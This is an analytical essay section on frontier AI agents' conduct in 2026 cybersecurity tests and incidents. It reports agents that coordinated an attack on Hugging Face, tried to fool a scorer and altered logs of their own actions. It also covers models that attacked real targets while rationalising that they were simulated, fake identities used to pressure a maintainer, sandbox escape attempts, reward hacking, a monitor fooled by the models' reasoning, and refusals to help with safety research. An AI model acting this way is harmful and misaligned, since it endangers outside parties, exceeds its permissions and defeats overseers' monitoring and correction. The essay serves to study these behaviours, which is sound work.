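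## The conduct of frontier agents in tests and incidents

A model that answers questions about being shut down cannot prevent it, but an agent can act. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 described the model working around a broken test, which pessimists cited as a first sign of what agents would do. In 2026, stronger agents went much further outside their tasks. Investigators could read much of the agents' reasoning, and in some cases they reran the models with the evidence changed. All the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, and in most of them the agent's task was impossible or seemed to be.

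### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called the flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

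OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, using AI tools to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

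The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR found that more of them mainly sought information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work, or access to it. METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining when the attack was growing fastest, but did not have time to check the labels closely. Ninety-seven agents cited the scorer, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping the other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%.

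The agents took an interest in the scorer because they expected it to check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI had not set it up to do. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had been told that other approaches would fail, and they had read the benchmark's paper, so they thought they would be caught. They spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, including altering the target programs and the records of their own actions.

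This is fairly strong evidence of consequentialist reasoning. The agents held back an answer that would have worked because they predicted that it would fail. They would have done better with a simple habit of submitting the flag once they found it.

One agent's trace comes close to meeting the definition of online search. Shortly before submitting, the agent considered an experiment on the scorer. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%, so it dropped the idea. Nobody tested whether changing those estimates would change its decision.

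The agents also showed the kind of instrumental behaviour that pessimists expect from a system that searches widely. They collected passwords and gained access to other computers, and some described more general capabilities as worth having for the group.

However, several agents ended their own runs, or took steps likely to end them, to get information for the others. Most of them had little budget left or thought they had already disqualified themselves. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then decided that its prospects were probably near zero anyway. A consequentialist system can behave like this if it values running only as a means to something else, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have gained nothing from doing so.

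Learned habits could also explain much of this. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases. Over 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board at the time joined the attack, many without a clear idea of how it would help them. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", which sounds more like following a crowd than comparing outcomes.

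Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, but the hacking continued. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. A system set on passing its test would have a reason to keep quiet, but one that had only learned to complete tasks might also stay quiet because it didn't think of reporting. One agent dismissed the idea because it was not its task.

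### Models that discounted signs of a real target

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test with a secret string to find. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and calls the model's willingness to cause harm for the sake of the task reckless.

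Anthropic then reran three of the models from chosen points in their transcripts, with the evidence or the reasoning changed:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the target was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet | It never used its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of reruns |
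| Internal research model | Its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real | It stopped in 100% of reruns, compared with 5.5% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23% of reruns, mostly just reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never acted |

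The behavior in the first row is consistent with search, although it appears to fail the third condition because the model's assessment changed and its choice did not. A planner whose only goal was the flag would behave the same way, since its plan would work equally well against a real target. Several times, before a step that was not itself harmful, Mythos 5 noted that the step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

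The other rows are evidence that the models were not such single-minded planners. After the explicit statement or the operator's note, the models abandoned their plans even though the plans would still have worked. The models seem to have had some constraint against attacking real or forbidden targets, but it was weak enough that Mythos 5 could reason its way around it unless the warning was unmistakable.

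The timing of a warning also mattered. In reruns, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% after three turns. For a planner with fixed aims, it should not matter how recently it read a rule that still applies. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The pattern is some of the best evidence for over-learned task completion, a trained habit of continuing that no longer depends on whether continuing makes sense.

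Two of the models were also willing to give up. The internal research model's target had shut down partway through the exercise. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding the target gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, which a system with a strong desire for the flag would not do. The command failed because of another configuration error, and the model went on to attack a third party.

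### The UK government's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

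AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had internet access during the tests and that the testers had turned off some safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also misconfigured the tasks, leaving them without an apparent solution, which in its view pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches.

AISI later described Mythos 5's actions as an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning one that goes through software other people install. To pressure a maintainer with fake identities, an agent has to predict how a person will respond. Its planning therefore seems to have extended from computers to people, as pessimists expect.

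An agent that has only learned to keep trying could do the same when a task has no apparent solution. It could draw the method from the many accounts of fraud and manipulation in human text, without needing to invent it through search.

According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told to avoid social engineering. If the agents had no such instruction, their conduct does not show whether they would have obeyed one. A different model, Opus 4.7, did obey the operator's note in Anthropic's reruns.

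### What impossible tasks reward

Training could produce this kind of persistence without giving a model any wider aim. Suppose that a developer uses the update DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, with 16 attempts at a task that has no honest solution. As before, the reward teaches the model nothing if all 16 fail. If one attempt fools the checker, its advantage is

$$\frac{1-\frac{1}{16}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{15}{16}}} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$$

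The other 15 attempts each get about −0.26, including any that correctly reported the task was impossible. Broken tasks can therefore train a model to cheat, and they never train it to stop unless the developer adds a reward for stopping. This is a concrete example of the earlier worry that sparse feedback leaves room for instrumental strategies.

OpenAI and Anthropic may use different updates, but Anthropic's experiments support the same conclusion. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of its production models in it. None of them attacked, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating attacked in 38% of runs.

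Anthropic also tested the opposite kind of training, which includes deliberately impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. Starting from a checkpoint midway through the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5, it trained one version with more of these and other alignment tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8 in that version, compared with 4.1 in the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had removed early versions of such tasks from the model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now calls the removal a mistake.

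The amount of reinforcement learning therefore seems to matter less than what it rewards. We can't tell from these experiments whether the training changed a habit or an objective, because either change could produce the same rates.

### Misconduct and ability

If better reasoning made misconduct more likely regardless of training, the strongest models should misbehave most. Anthropic's simulations show no such pattern. One set gave models a hacking exercise that they could solve only by leaving its scope, and the other gave them ordinary technical work that they could not finish without testing the limits of a sandbox (a closed-off environment):

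| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1, the most capable of these models, never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to attempt an escape, although its chart shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6. An automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct in these runs, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test.

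By contrast, AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But better reasoning may not be the cause of the increase, since successive models also differ in their training.

Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that some or all of the situation was fake. They might have behaved better towards a target they believed was real. Anthropic also warns that models may learn to recognise evaluations and behave better in them, so recognising a test could raise or lower the rate of harmful actions.

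Pessimists can reasonably reply to the low rates that Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens by default, and developers now train against misconduct they can see. That training could leave the underlying search as broad as before. Still, the variation between models rules out the simpler claim that stronger reasoning always brings more misconduct.

Rates also don't measure severity. In a separate study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, AISI counted any action outside the permitted scope as cheating. It treated its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor could miss cases. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

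### Rules that models acknowledge and then break

Models that misbehave in these tests often recognise the rules they break. The Decoder reports that in AISI's study of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable.

Anthropic's follow-up questions show how such exceptions can arise. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model said it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do. When Mythos 5 admitted it might be doing real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases, and stopped or cut back in only 7%.

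A system that cared only about getting the flag would not need these excuses. They suggest that the models had a norm against harming outsiders, and that the push to finish the task changed how they interpreted the evidence. But excuses can also help a model pursue its goal if someone is reading them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic told it the answers were private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic does not consider this difference large, and it found no attempt to evade oversight in the incidents themselves.

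Whatever caused the excuses, they made an automated monitor less likely to flag Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Readable traces are a weaker safeguard than Kidd hoped if a monitor accepts the excuses in them.

Models sometimes put a norm ahead of the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no cases, but two Claude models frequently refused to help. Over-learned task completion cannot explain these refusals, and a wish to make the research fail explains them poorly, because a researcher can respond to an open refusal by giving the work to another model.

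### Separating reasoning from time, tools and training

None of these incidents isolates the effect of inference-time compute. OpenAI's agents had different budgets, and one with a large budget became a major coordinator, while agents that had nearly used up theirs volunteered for risky experiments. But the agents knew roughly how much they had left and planned around it, so a larger budget changed which role made sense for an agent as well as how long it could reason.

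The models differed in other ways too. OpenAI called the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack a "highly-persistent internal model", so its persistence may have come from its training. Anthropic's four incidents involved four models with different training, and the runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Long runs also produce more misconduct simply because they offer more chances for it. An agent with a constant 1% chance of leaving its task in each hour would do so in about 10% of 10-hour runs and 29% of 34-hour runs, even though its reasoning would be no more consequentialist in the longer runs.

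A cleaner test would give one model the same impossible task at several effort settings, with the same tools, instructions and number of actions, and compare how often it tries to go outside the task. Researchers should count attempts rather than successes, because a model that reasons for longer may also be better at carrying out an attack it would have tried anyway. The controlled experiments on reasoning length mostly used questions and games and found effects in no consistent direction, so they give little basis for predicting the result.
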